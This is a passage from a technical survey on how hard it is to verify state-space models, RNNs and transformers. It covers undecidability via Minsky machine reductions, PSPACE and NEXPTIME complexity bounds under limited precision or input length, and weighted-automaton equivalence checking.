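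To check a step, the SSM needs the current value of the counter and the previous state. Both depend on earlier letters, so the recurrence has to supply them. Everything else is a comparison at a single position, which the ReLU network φ can do.

### How a layer remembers the previous bit

The counter is easy, because a layer can add up the changes. The previous state is harder, because φ receives h_t and x_t but not h_{t-1}. Alsmann and Lange solve this with a method from Sarrof and colleagues. For a sequence of bits x_1, x_2, …, the layer computes

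h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t

Starting from 0, the bits 1, 0, 1 give the values 1, 0.25 and 1.0625. In binary these are 1, 0.01 and 1.0001. Each step moves the older bits two places to the right and puts the new bit in front of the point. The value of h_t always falls into one of four intervals:

| Current bit | Previous bit | Range of h_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 13/12 |
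| 1 | 1 | 5/4 to 4/3 |

The upper ends are the limits when all the older bits are 1, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Because of the gaps between the intervals, a ReLU network can read the previous bit. One way is to subtract the current bit, which leaves v = h_t − x_t, and then compute

ReLU(8v − 1) − ReLU(8v − 2)

The formula gives 0 if v is at most 1/8 and 1 if v is at least 1/4. It correctly gives 1 after the bits 1, 0, where v = 0.25, and 0 after the bits 1, 0, 1, where v = 0.0625.

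Dividing by 2 instead of 4 would remove the gap, just as using ordinary binary digits would in Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks. Sarrof and colleagues point out that without the gap, rounding could make a previous 0 indistinguishable from a previous 1.

Siegelmann and Sontag's network may need every digit of a stack again later, while the SSM needs only the most recent of its older bits and can lose the rest to rounding without harm. Suppose the layer keeps four binary places after the point and every bit is 1. Then h_t goes from 1 to 1.25 to 1.3125 and stays there, because the next exact value, 1.328125, rounds back to 1.3125. The value 1.3125 is in the range for a 1 that follows a 1. If the layer always rounds up, h_t settles at 1.375, slightly above that range. Alsmann and Lange therefore widen all four ranges, this one to between 5/4 and 3/2, and find that six bits per number are enough.

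### Three layers check the run

Layer 1 keeps the count c. Its gate is 1 and its increment is +1 for u, −1 for d and 0 for e.

Layer 2 applies the memory method to the states. It has one coordinate for each state, which receives the bit 1 whenever the current letter enters that state. The coordinate for start begins at 1 and the others at 0, so that at the first letter the layer finds start as the previous state. Let S be 1 if the previous state was start, and let L be 1 if it was loop. Write [u] for a bit that is 1 if the current letter is u, and likewise for the other letters. The network φ then adds up four error terms:

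| Error | Term that is 1 if the error occurs and 0 otherwise |
|---|---|
| The letter is u, but the previous state was not start | ReLU([u] − S) |
| The letter is d or e, but the previous state was not loop | ReLU([d] + [e] − L) |
| The letter is d, and the count is now below zero | ReLU([d] − ReLU(c + 1) + ReLU(c)) |
| The letter is e, but the count is not zero | ReLU([e] − ReLU(ReLU(c + 1) − 2 ReLU(c))) |

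Layer 3 adds up the errors from all positions, again with gate 1. F is 1 when the current state is final and 0 otherwise. The output is ReLU(F − total errors), which is 1 if the word ends in the final state without errors and 0 otherwise.

On ude, the model computes the following values:

| Letter | Count | Coordinate for start | Coordinate for loop | Previous state | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
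| u | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | start | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1/16 | 5/4 | loop | 0 |
| e | 0 | 1/64 | 5/16 | loop | 0 |

The last letter enters the final state and the total is 0, so the model accepts. On ue, the count is still 1 when e arrives, so the fourth term is 1 and the model rejects.

On uudde, the second u is the only error. At that point the coordinate for start has fallen to 1/16, so S = 0 and the first term is 1. The next three letters are consistent with the count and with the state before them. An SSM accepts or rejects according to its output at the last position, so a model with only the first two layers would accept this word. Layer 3 prevents that by carrying the error forward to that position.

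This machine has only one run, so ude is the only word the model accepts. If we change the machine so that it stays in start forever, adding 1 at every step, the corresponding model accepts nothing.

The construction works for every Minsky machine. If the machine has n states, Alsmann and Lange use three layers with 2n + 9 coordinates: two copies of the n state bits, six bits for the possible actions, two counters and one coordinate for errors. They can encode the table of permitted steps because a ReLU network can reproduce any finite list of inputs and outputs. The size of the SSM depends on the length of the machine's program, not the length of its run, so one can write down the SSM without knowing whether the machine halts, as a reduction requires.

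Universality and equivalence are undecidable too, because the SSM rejects every word exactly when the machine never halts.

The proof for SSMs needs an alphabet with more than one letter, unlike Chen and colleagues' proof for RNNs. Their RNN simulates the machine itself, so its input only has to be long enough. The SSM instead reads the machine's steps from its input. A one-letter alphabet has only one word of each length, so the input could not specify which steps the machine took.

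### Why the usual restrictions do not help

Alsmann and Lange's model is both time-invariant and diagonal. The counters and the error total have gate 1, the memory has gate 1/4, and none of these gates depends on the input. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable even for SSMs with both properties.

Making the gates non-negative does not make the question decidable either, although it prevents some models from telling even numbers from odd ones. The construction's gate entries are all above 0 and at most 1, except for some zeros in coordinates that only pass on the current input, which φ could do without the hidden state. According to Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Mamba's gates lie in the same range. The range of its gates therefore does not rule out the construction, but that alone does not prove the theorem for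 Mamba, which ties the increment to the gate and computes its output with other functions. Limiting the number of layers also does not guarantee decidability, since satisfiability is already undecidable for some one-layer models with a two-dimensional hidden state.

The proof also works in log-precision arithmetic. Each letter changes a counter by at most 1, so on a word of n letters every counter stays between −n and n. For a million letters, 21 bits per counter are enough. The error total is at most a fixed multiple of n, and the memory needs only six bits for a word of any length. Alsmann and Lange conclude that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough to check any run correctly.

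Counters suit log-precision better than stacks do. A program can push n symbols onto a stack in n steps, and storing them all in a single number takes about 2n bits. A Minsky machine needs at least n steps to count to n, so the word that describes those steps is long enough for log-precision to give the SSM the bits it needs to store the count. Simulating an ordinary program on two counters can take a huge number of steps, but this doesn't matter for satisfiability, which puts no limit on word length.

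Non-linear RNNs can use counters in the same way. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a log-precision RNN whose updates are small ReLU networks can simulate a machine with counters. Such an RNN can run a Minsky machine by itself, one step per letter, so satisfiability is undecidable for these log-precision RNNs as well.

### What these models cannot compute

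Work on the expressive power of SSMs, meaning which languages they can recognise, shows that common SSMs fail at some simple tasks. It therefore seems surprising that they are so hard to verify.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that time-invariant and diagonal SSMs at log-precision can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of levels is fixed, however long the input, and whose number of gates grows polynomially with input length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. Because the number of levels doesn't grow with the input, a circuit has to do almost all its work in parallel.

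To prove this, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal unroll the recurrence. If A_t is the gate at step t and h_0 = 0, then

h_n = inc(x_n) + A_n inc(x_{n-1}) + A_n A_{n-1} inc(x_{n-2}) + … + A_n … A_2 inc(x_1)

In a time-invariant SSM, each product of gates is a power of one fixed matrix. In a diagonal SSM, it consists of separate products of numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both and add up n terms, so they can find the hidden state at every position without working through the sequence step by step. This method fails for gates that are arbitrary matrices and depend on the input. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the TC0 limit from logarithmic to polynomial precision.

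Following five balls in a row through a list of swaps, and saying where each ball ends up, is a simple task that probably lies outside TC0. It is among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. If it is, no S4 or Mamba model can follow the balls through lists of every length. An RNN can do so by storing the current arrangement, which is one of 120.

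Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained models on a version of this task with 60 arrangements. A one-layer RNN learned it at every length they tested, while S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove a sharper limit for diagonal SSMs at finite precision, one that does not depend on any conjecture. It holds even if the gates are complex numbers and depend on the input. A single layer can track a reversible system only if the order of the changes makes no difference, as in addition modulo 60. The order of swaps does matter, so tracking the positions of three balls as they are swapped requires two layers. Four balls require three layers, and no number of layers is enough for five.

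Sarrof and colleagues prove that SSMs with non-negative gates and a fixed number of bits after the binary point can recognise a regular language if and only if it is star-free. A regular language is one that some finite automaton accepts. It is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using concatenation, union and complement, without the star operation, which repeats a pattern any number of times. For example, the words ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they are exactly the words that begin with a, end with b, and contain neither aa nor bb. The bit strings with an even number of 1s do not form a star-free language.

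Sarrof and colleagues build SSMs from simple memory cells to show that they can recognise all star-free languages. A cell's gate is 0 for letters the cell should store, which erases the old content, and 1 for all other letters, which preserves it. By a known theorem, every star-free language has a stack of such cells that recognises it, where each cell reacts to the current letter and to the previous contents of the cells below. The recurrence h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t supplies those previous contents.

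Newer architectures can do more. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues study models with a linear recurrence, which they call linear RNNs, and place them in a sequence of classes along with non-linear RNNs. Each class in the table contains the ones above it:

| Model | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| S4, Mamba | TC0 | Solvable by circuits with a fixed number of levels |
| Permutation-diagonal models | NC1 | Solvable by circuits with logarithmically many levels |
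| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | As NC1, but the gates add and multiply numbers, and the circuit accepts if the result is positive |
| Non-linear RNNs, log-precision | L | Solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Non-linear RNNs, polynomial precision | P | Solvable in polynomial time |

In every row except the first, some model of that type can solve one of the hardest problems in its class. Every linear RNN belongs to PNC1 or a smaller class, so it is almost as easy to run in parallel as a transformer, which is probably not true of non-linear RNNs. In an experiment on following a path through a graph, the non-linear RNN remained nearly perfect on graphs up to three times as large as those in training, while Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and a transformer all got much worse.

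### Why a weak model can be hard to verify

These limits bound how hard it can be to determine whether a given model accepts a given word. Satisfiability is the question of whether the model accepts any word at all. For that question to be undecidable, the model only needs to be able to check a run that the word already spells out.

Checking a run takes little computational power. In ude, one can check each step independently, because the count after a step is the number of u's so far minus the number of d's, and the preceding letter includes the state before the step. A TC0 circuit can therefore compute all the counts in parallel, check all the steps in parallel, and combine the results with one AND gate. Finding a run is harder because no algorithm can compute, for every machine, a limit on how long a word to try.

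A short formula can state the whole check. Alsmann, Noori and Lange translate rules about the order and number of past letters into log-precision SSMs. For the machine above, the rules are that no letter comes before a u, every d or e comes directly after a u or d, there are at least as many u's as d's so far at every d and equally many at every e, and the last letter is e. Only ude satisfies them all. Similar rules describe the halting runs of any Minsky machine, and they are simple enough for the same translation to turn them into either a diagonal or a time-invariant SSM.

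The theorem about star-free languages doesn't contradict this, because it only determines which regular languages an SSM can recognise. Sarrof and colleagues show that the same kind of SSM also recognises some non-regular languages, such as a^n b^n c^n, by using unbounded counters. The descriptions of a Minsky machine's halting runs need not form a regular language either. The proof only requires an SSM to maintain an unbounded count and test whether it is zero, which it can do even if it cannot tell whether the count is even.

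Training may rarely produce the exact counters that the undecidability proof uses. Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba models with one to three layers on words of the form a^n b^n with up to 50 letters. The models were perfect at those lengths, but got 4% to 21% of the words right at lengths 51 to 100, and none at lengths 101 to 150. On star-free languages, Mamba stayed accurate on words longer than those in training. These results are some reason to think that trained models are easier to verify than the worst cases, but they do not provide an algorithm for verifying them.

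Transformers also combine limited power with undecidable verification. They too can solve only problems in TC0, as earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for transformer encoders of the kind usually studied in work on expressive power.

A model can also be powerful in this sense and easy to verify. A finite automaton with 120 states can follow the five balls through any list of swaps, which S4 and Mamba probably cannot do. Yet deciding whether this automaton accepts at least one word only requires a search through its 120 states. Fixed-width arithmetic also makes satisfiability decidable for SSMs because it leaves them only finitely many hidden states.

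## How hard is verification once precision or input length is limited?

Fixed-width arithmetic or a limit on input length makes satisfiability decidable, but there can still be more hidden states or input words than any computer could list. The remaining question is how much time and memory an algorithm needs to decide it.

### Cutting loops out of a long word

If an SSM has L layers and each layer's hidden state has d coordinates of b bits, the hidden states together take up Ldb bits, so there are at most 2^(Ldb) joint states. The joint state after reading a letter depends only on that letter and the previous joint state.

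Suppose the model accepts a word with more than 2^(Ldb) letters. The word has more letters than there are joint states, so the model must be in the same joint state before two different letters. Deleting the first of these letters and everything up to, but not including, the second gives a shorter word. The model continues from the same state through the same remaining letters, including the last one, so it accepts the shorter word too. Repeating this leaves an accepted word with at most 2^(Ldb) letters. Alsmann and Lange give the larger bound 2^(2Ldb) because they also require the layers' inputs to match at the two positions, which is unnecessary if the last letter is always kept.

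For example, when the counter D from the first section is stored in 8 bits, its count sticks at 127, so it accepts 300 a's followed by 127 b's. The count is 1 both after the first letter and just before the last, and deleting everything between those two points leaves ab.

An SSM with 2 layers, 16 coordinates per layer and 8 bits per coordinate has up to 2^256 joint states, or about 10^77. No computer could store a list of them all, but each one fits in 256 bits.

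### Searching with little memory

The search for an accepted word can guess the word one letter at a time, storing only the current joint state and the number of letters so far instead of the list. After each guess, it computes the new joint state and discards the old one. It accepts if the model outputs 1 and rejects if that hasn't happened after 2^(Ldb) letters. In the example, the state and the letter count together take about 512 bits, although the word could have 10^77 letters.

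Savitch's theorem turns any such procedure into an ordinary algorithm that doesn't guess and uses at most about the square of the memory. To check whether the model can get from joint state p to joint state q in at most 2^k steps, the algorithm tries every possible midpoint m. For each one, it checks whether the model can get from p to m, and then from m to q, in at most 2^(k−1) steps each, reusing the same memory for the second check. In the example, there are 256 levels of halving, and storing one midpoint per level takes 8 kilobytes. However, the algorithm can take about 2^65,792 steps to run, because it may try up to 2^256 midpoints at every level.

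Satisfiability is therefore in PSPACE when the bit-width is constant or written in unary. The same algorithm can check equivalence by running two models side by side and searching for a word on which they differ. It can also check a rule given by a finite automaton by storing the automaton's state as well.

If the problem statement gives the bit-width in binary, the upper bound weakens to EXPSPACE, because the memory needed grows exponentially with the number of digits. A bit-width of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but one joint state then fills Ld million bits.

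### From temporal logic to an SSM

Alsmann and Lange start from linear temporal logic on finite words to show that PSPACE is the right complexity class for diagonal SSMs. Formulas in this logic describe which basic facts hold at each position of a word. They use "not", "and", "next p" (p holds at the next position) and "p until q" (q holds now or later, and p holds from now until just before then). Deciding whether some word satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete.

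Alsmann and Lange translate each formula into a diagonal SSM whose size is polynomial in the size of the formula. The formula looks ahead, while an SSM only has information about the past, so the SSM reads the word backwards. It then reaches the first letter last, at the position where its output counts. Each part of the formula has its own coordinate, which is 1 at positions where that part holds and 0 elsewhere. Lower layers compute the smaller parts:

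| Formula | What the layer computes |
|---|---|
| not p | 1 − p |
| p and q | ReLU(p + q − 1) |
| next p | The previous value of p, using the memory h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + p_t |
| p until q | h_t = p_t h_{t-1} + q_t, with output min(1, h_t) |

The formula "p until q" holds at a position if q holds there, or if p holds there and "p until q" holds at the next position. The layer for "until" reads the word in reverse, so it has already computed the value at the next position. It sets its value to 1 when q holds. Otherwise, it keeps the old value if p holds and resets it to 0 if p fails.

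Suppose p holds at the first two positions of a four-letter word, q holds at the third, and neither holds at the fourth. Reading backwards, the layer computes 0, 1, 1, 1 and accepts. If p holds at the first position of a three-letter word, neither holds at the second, and q holds at the third, the layer computes 1, 0, 0 and rejects.

This layer needs an input-dependent gate because its gate is p_t. With a constant gate g, the old value would contribute g h_{t-1} at every step, so the layer couldn't keep it when p holds and erase it when p fails.

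The layer for "next" needs six bits, and Alsmann and Lange conclude that six bits are enough for the whole model. But the function min(1, h_t) applies only to the output, so if p and q both hold at fifty positions in a row, the stored value climbs to 50. The output is still 1 if overflow saturates, leaving the value at its maximum, but if overflow wraps around to the other end of the range, the value can return to 0 and give the wrong answer. Replacing the gate with "p and not q" avoids the problem, because h_t is then always 0 or 1.

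Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for diagonal SSMs, even at six bits per number. The problem stays in PSPACE with more bits, as long as the bit-width is constant or written in unary.

### Limiting the length of the input

If the limit on input length is written in unary, satisfiability is in NP, even with exact arithmetic. The certificate is an accepted word, which has polynomial length and can be checked by running the model on it.

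Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from 0-1 integer programming, which asks whether some vector v of zeros and ones satisfies Av = b, where the matrix A and the vector b contain whole numbers. When A has one row, the question is whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For the list 3, 5, 2, the letters a, b and c stand for the three numbers in order. One coordinate of the SSM adds up the numbers as their letters are read, and three more count how often each letter occurs. The model accepts if the sum equals the target and no letter occurs twice.

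For the target 7, the model accepts bc, since 5 + 2 = 7. For the target 6, only aa and ccc have the right sum, and both repeat a letter, so the model accepts nothing. All gates are 1, so the model is both time-invariant and diagonal. Satisfiability with a unary length limit is NP-complete for both types.

A limit written in binary allows exponentially longer words, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. For diagonal SSMs, the temporal-logic translation also shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard. If any word satisfies a formula of size s, some word with at most s·2^s letters does. For s = 20, that limit is about 21 million letters, which takes only 25 binary digits to write.

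Deployed models often have both a fixed bit-width and a length limit. The search through joint states then only needs to count letters and stop at the limit. The problem is therefore in PSPACE when the bit-width is constant or written in unary, even if the length limit is written in binary.

### The table of results and its gaps

Alsmann and Lange's results are as follows:

| Setting | Time-invariant SSMs | Diagonal SSMs |
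|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Log-precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant bit-width | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (from six bits) |
| Bit-width in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit-width in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

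Alsmann and Lange leave open whether time-invariant SSMs are easier to verify, since these SSMs cannot use the layer for "until". They also expect an EXPSPACE lower bound for bit-widths written in binary to be hard to prove. No later paper appears to have closed these gaps, but methods from the undecidability proof are enough to close them. The three arguments below are not in Alsmann and Lange's paper, and the two about fixed-width arithmetic assume that overflow saturates.

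With constant or unary bit-width, verification is PSPACE-complete for time-invariant SSMs too. To prove hardness, take a Turing machine that uses n cells of memory. A word can list the contents of its memory after every step, with one letter per cell. The letter for the cell that the machine is reading also records the machine's state. Whether a letter is correct depends only on the same cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, which are the letters n − 1, n and n + 1 places back. One memory layer supplies the previous letter, so a chain of n + 1 layers supplies all three. The model compares the first n letters with the machine's starting memory, and a running total with gate 1 records any error. The model accepts a word exactly when the word lists a correct run that reaches the accepting state. Every gate is constant and diagonal, and six bits are still enough.

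This argument also needs only a small alphabet. The temporal-logic translation, by contrast, uses a separate letter for every set of basic facts, so m facts give 2^m letters, which Alsmann and Lange count as part of the model's size.

**Bit-width in binary.** The SSM in the undecidability proof checks a word that describes a run of a Minsky machine. With b bits, its counters can reach nearly 2^b. Counters of that size can store the two stacks of a Turing machine with about b/2 bits of memory, using a third counter to multiply and divide by 4. All counters are correct and within range up to the first mistake in the word, so the SSM detects that mistake, and its error total can then never return to 0. Since b can be exponential in its number of binary digits, the SSM can check runs of machines that use exponential memory. The problem is therefore EXPSPACE-complete, and the SSM is again time-invariant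 and diagonal.

With exact arithmetic and a length limit written in binary, each listing of the memory can have exponentially many cells, too many for a chain of layers. Instead, each letter also includes a claim about what its cell held one step earlier. If a listing has N letters, the claim at position t must match the contents at position t − N. The possible contents are numbered from 1, and B is a base larger than all these numbers. The SSM adds up the contents multiplied by 1/B^t and, separately, the claims multiplied by 1/B^(t−N), leaving out the last listing's contents and the first listing's claims. The two totals are equal exactly when every claim is right. Coordinates with gate 1/B produce the multipliers, one starting at the beginning of the word and the other at the end of the first listing. The first listing can include a proposed solution of exponential length for the machine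 to check, so the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for both types of SSM.

So in all these settings, restricting SSMs to constant gates does not make the worst case easier.

### Fixed-precision RNNs

The loop-cutting argument does not depend on the SSM's recurrence being linear, so it also works for RNNs. Korsky and Berwick, in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, turn an RNN with m hidden units of k bits each into a finite automaton with 2^(mk) states. Conversely, they turn an automaton into a ReLU RNN with one unit per letter-state pair, as Bollig does for probabilistic automata. After the RNN reads a letter, the unit for that letter and the automaton's new state is 1, and all others are 0.

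An automaton that checks whether a word over {a, b} has an even number of a's becomes a network with four units, one for each pair of a letter and a state. If the state is "even" and an a arrives, the unit for (a, odd) gets 1 for the letter, 1 for the move to "odd" and a constant −1, for a total of 1. The unit for (a, even) gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because an a does not lead from "even" to "even".

An RNN can be much smaller than the equivalent automaton, because it can run several automata side by side. With the one-letter alphabet {a}, an automaton with p states can check whether the length of a word is divisible by p. An RNN that checks divisibility by all of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 needs 41 units, the sum of these numbers. The equivalent automaton needs 30,030 states, their product, and the shortest non-empty word the RNN accepts has 30,030 letters.

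*Independent Languages and Witnesses of Dependence (Non-satisfaction)* (2026) notes that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether several given automata all accept a common word. Korsky and Berwick's construction runs these automata side by side in a single RNN that accepts exactly their common words, and its hidden units hold only 0 or 1. Satisfiability is therefore PSPACE-complete for fixed-precision ReLU RNNs, as it is for SSMs.

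Later work finds similar links for other types of network. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) shows that a second-order RNN, which multiplies the input by the hidden state, can simulate an automaton with n states using n + 1 units of bounded precision. The number of units no longer depends on the alphabet, because the network can in effect use a different matrix for each letter. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) reports that simple RNNs and gated recurrent units (GRUs) are as powerful as finite automata in the limit where their weights grow without bound and their squashing functions become step functions.

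Comparing an RNN with an automaton is hard even over a finite set of words. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that an RNN and an automaton assign to the same word in such a set. Their proof is a reduction from 3SAT, and they note that it extends to finite-precision RNNs.

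### Does the proof apply to the program that runs?

A proof about fixed-width arithmetic assumes a rule for rounding and overflow and an order of operations. The deployed program may use a different order. Because an SSM's recurrence is linear, a program can split a long input into blocks, process them in parallel, and combine the results. This gives the same answer as processing the input letter by letter in exact arithmetic, but may give a different one in fixed-width arithmetic.

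The 8-bit counter D shows the difference on 200 a's followed by 127 b's. When D reads the word letter by letter, the count reaches 127, stays there until the b's begin, and then falls to 0, so D accepts. A parallel program can instead split the 327 letters into three blocks of 109, whose totals are 109, 73 and −109. Adding the first two totals gives 127, because 182 is too large to store, and adding the third then gives 18. Adding the last two first gives −36, and adding that to 109 gives 73. D rejects in both cases, so a proof that it accepts this word would hold for the sequential program but not for the parallel ones.

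If overflow wraps around instead, every order of addition gives 73, because addition is then modulo 256. However, wrap-around can break the original layer for "until".

Floating-point numbers have the same problem without any overflow. The common 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits, so it stores 2,048 exactly but rounds 2,049 to 2,048. A program that counts 4,000 a's one at a time therefore gets stuck at 2,048, while one that counts two blocks of 2,000 and adds the results gets 4,000.

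Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) state that their results in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* hold in fixed-precision arithmetic only if the order of evaluation is fixed. Even the value of a single dot product can depend on the order in which the program adds its terms.

Whether the loop-cutting argument works also depends on how the program divides the input. Suppose it processes chunks of 64 letters and carries the rounded hidden states from one chunk to the next. The new states then depend only on the previous ones and the current chunk, so one can cut out loops made of whole chunks. If the program instead repeatedly splits the entire input in half, deleting letters changes all the later groupings, so the argument no longer applies and verifying the program needs a different proof.

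If only the order of additions within a single step is unknown, a verifier can allow every result that some order would produce. The PSPACE search then guesses one of these results as well as an input letter at each step. If it finds no violation, the property holds for all those orders. Non-linear RNNs mostly have this milder problem, because programs normally run them one step at a time.

The rounding rule can also change what a model can compute. Softmax attention gives each position a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the smallest positive number a transformer can store is 1/16, equal weights on 100 positions all round to zero, and the transformer loses the information at those positions. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) work around this with a second attention layer that attends only to the early positions where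 the first layer still worked. They prove that fixed-precision transformers with softmax attention and no positional information, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, can express exactly the temporal-logic formulas whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

### Why transformers are harder to verify

At each position, a transformer uses attention to score the vectors at other positions and combines them according to the scores. Earlier letters therefore remain available however long the input is, without a hidden state carried from letter to letter. An RNN or SSM must store any information it uses about earlier letters in its hidden state.

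Bergsträßer and colleagues study unique hard attention, where each position copies the vector from the single position with the highest score. They prove that satisfiability and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers. Their hardness proof is a reduction from a tiling problem, where one has to fill a grid with square tiles so that neighbouring edges match. The grid has 2^N columns and any number of rows. The input lists the tiles row by row, with the column number in binary before each tile. With N = 2, two rows look like this:

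00s# 01t# 10u# 11v# 00w# 01x# 10y# 11z#

To check that x fits above t, the transformer finds the most recent earlier tile with column number 01. It compares N bits to find that tile, so its size only needs to grow polynomially with N. An RNN reading the same list would have to store the whole previous row, which has 2^N tiles.

Some transformers of size polynomial in n accept no word shorter than 2^(2^n) letters. Verifying these transformers remains decidable even with exact arithmetic, because unique hard attention copies one vector instead of adding up many, so the numbers never need more than polynomially many bits.

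In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer and colleagues study a different model, in which attention combines several positions and the order of the letters is given by a positional embedding, a vector that depends on each letter's position. In fixed-width arithmetic, satisfiability is in NEXPTIME if the embedding repeats with a period that counts towards the model's size. If any embedding is allowed and overflow saturates, satisfiability is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard. For their more expressive class of transformers, satisfiability with a length limit is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary.

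The NEXPTIME upper bound is consistent with the EXPSPACE-hardness result because the two concern different models. Bergsträßer and colleagues' transformers have no positional embeddings, but they can restrict attention to earlier positions and pick the most recent of several equally good matches. This lets them find the tile below a given one.

With unbounded precision, attention that averages over positions makes satisfiability undecidable again. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* for transformers with only two layers of softmax attention, no positional embeddings and no restriction of attention to earlier positions. Such a transformer can use only how often each letter occurs before the end marker, not the order of the letters.

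A transformer can multiply these counts using only averages. If a word has x a's and y b's among n positions, the first layer can compute the fraction x/n. The second layer can average a value that is x/n at every b and 0 elsewhere, which gives xy/n². The transformer can therefore test whether the counts solve a polynomial equation. For x² = y, it would accept aabbbb. Satisfiability then becomes Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable problem of whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. According to the paper, its key constructions also work in log-precision arithmetic.

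The main results for unlimited input length are:

| Model | Arithmetic | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| SSMs and ReLU RNNs | Fixed width, constant or in unary | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformers with periodic positional embeddings | Fixed width | In NEXPTIME |
| Transformers with arbitrary positional embeddings | Fixed width, saturating | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformers with unique hard attention | Exact or fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete |
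| Transformers with softmax attention and no positional embeddings | Unbounded precision | Undecidable |

A fixed-size state limits how hard verification can be relative to the size of the model, but it can also force the model to be much larger. If an RNN with m bits of hidden state accepts any word, it accepts one with at most 2^m letters. To recognise a language whose shortest word has 2^(2^n) letters, it therefore needs at least 2^n bits. For n = 20 that is more than a million bits, and the PSPACE search for an accepted word would have to store all of them at every step. Replacing a transformer that recognises such a language with an equivalent RNN lowers the complexity class of verification only because the network becomes much larger.

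## Which restrictions on the architecture help when arithmetic is exact?

Limited precision makes verification decidable because it leaves a model with finitely many hidden states. Exact arithmetic allows infinitely many, so decidability has to come from restricting the number of layers, the gates, or how the network turns its last hidden state into an answer. It also depends on the property being checked. For SSMs with one layer and a linear output, an algorithm can quickly decide whether two models always compute the same number, but whether one model's output ever reaches a threshold is undecidable unless the gates are very restricted.

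### One linear layer is a weighted automaton

Take one SSM layer with d coordinates over a finite alphabet, and let its output be a linear function of the hidden state, with no ReLU. At each letter, the layer multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector. A WFA can only multiply, but an extra coordinate that always equals 1 turns the addition into part of a multiplication. If we write the state as the row vector (1, h), the matrix for the letter x is

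T(x) with rows (1, inc(x)) and (0, gate(x)ᵀ)

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the gate, because h is now a row. The layer is therefore a WFA with d + 1 states. For the counter D, with gate 1 and increments +1 and −1, these are the two-state matrices given in the first section. Conversely, a WFA with n states is a linear layer with n coordinates and no increments.

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove the corresponding result for second-order RNNs, which multiply the input by the hidden state. If such a network has no non-linear function and reads each symbol as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, it computes the same function as a WFA with one state per hidden unit. The 1 selects a matrix from the network's weights, which is the automaton's matrix for that symbol.

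### Comparing two linear models

To decide whether two linear models agree on every word, one can run them side by side and look at the space that their joint states span. Let one model be D without its ReLU output, so that it outputs the count h. Let the other keep the number p of a's and the number q of b's, and output p − q. The joint state is (1, h, p, q), and the shortest words give

| Word | Joint state | Difference of outputs, h − p + q |
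|---|---|---|
| empty | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| b | (1, −1, 0, 1) | 0 |

The state after any two-letter word is a linear combination of these three vectors. The state after aa is (1, 2, 2, 0), which is twice the vector for a minus the vector for the empty word. Similarly, the state after bb is twice the vector for b minus the vector for the empty word. The state after ab or ba is (1, 0, 1, 1), which is the vector for a plus the vector for b minus the vector for the empty word. Because each letter acts linearly, the states after longer words are also combinations of the same three vectors. The difference between the two models' outputs is linear in the state and is 0 on all three vectors, so it is 0 on every word. If the second model added 0.98 instead of 1 for each b, the difference on the word b would be −0.02, and the algorithm would return b as a counterexample.

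*Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) gives the general procedure for checking equivalence. The procedure keeps a list of words whose states are linearly independent, extends each word on the list by each letter, and adds the new word only if its state is not a linear combination of the states already found. Automata with n and m states have joint states with n + m entries, so the list holds at most n + m words. If the automata differ, they differ on a word with at most n + m − 1 letters. The number of arithmetic operations grows like (n + m)³ times the size of the alphabet.

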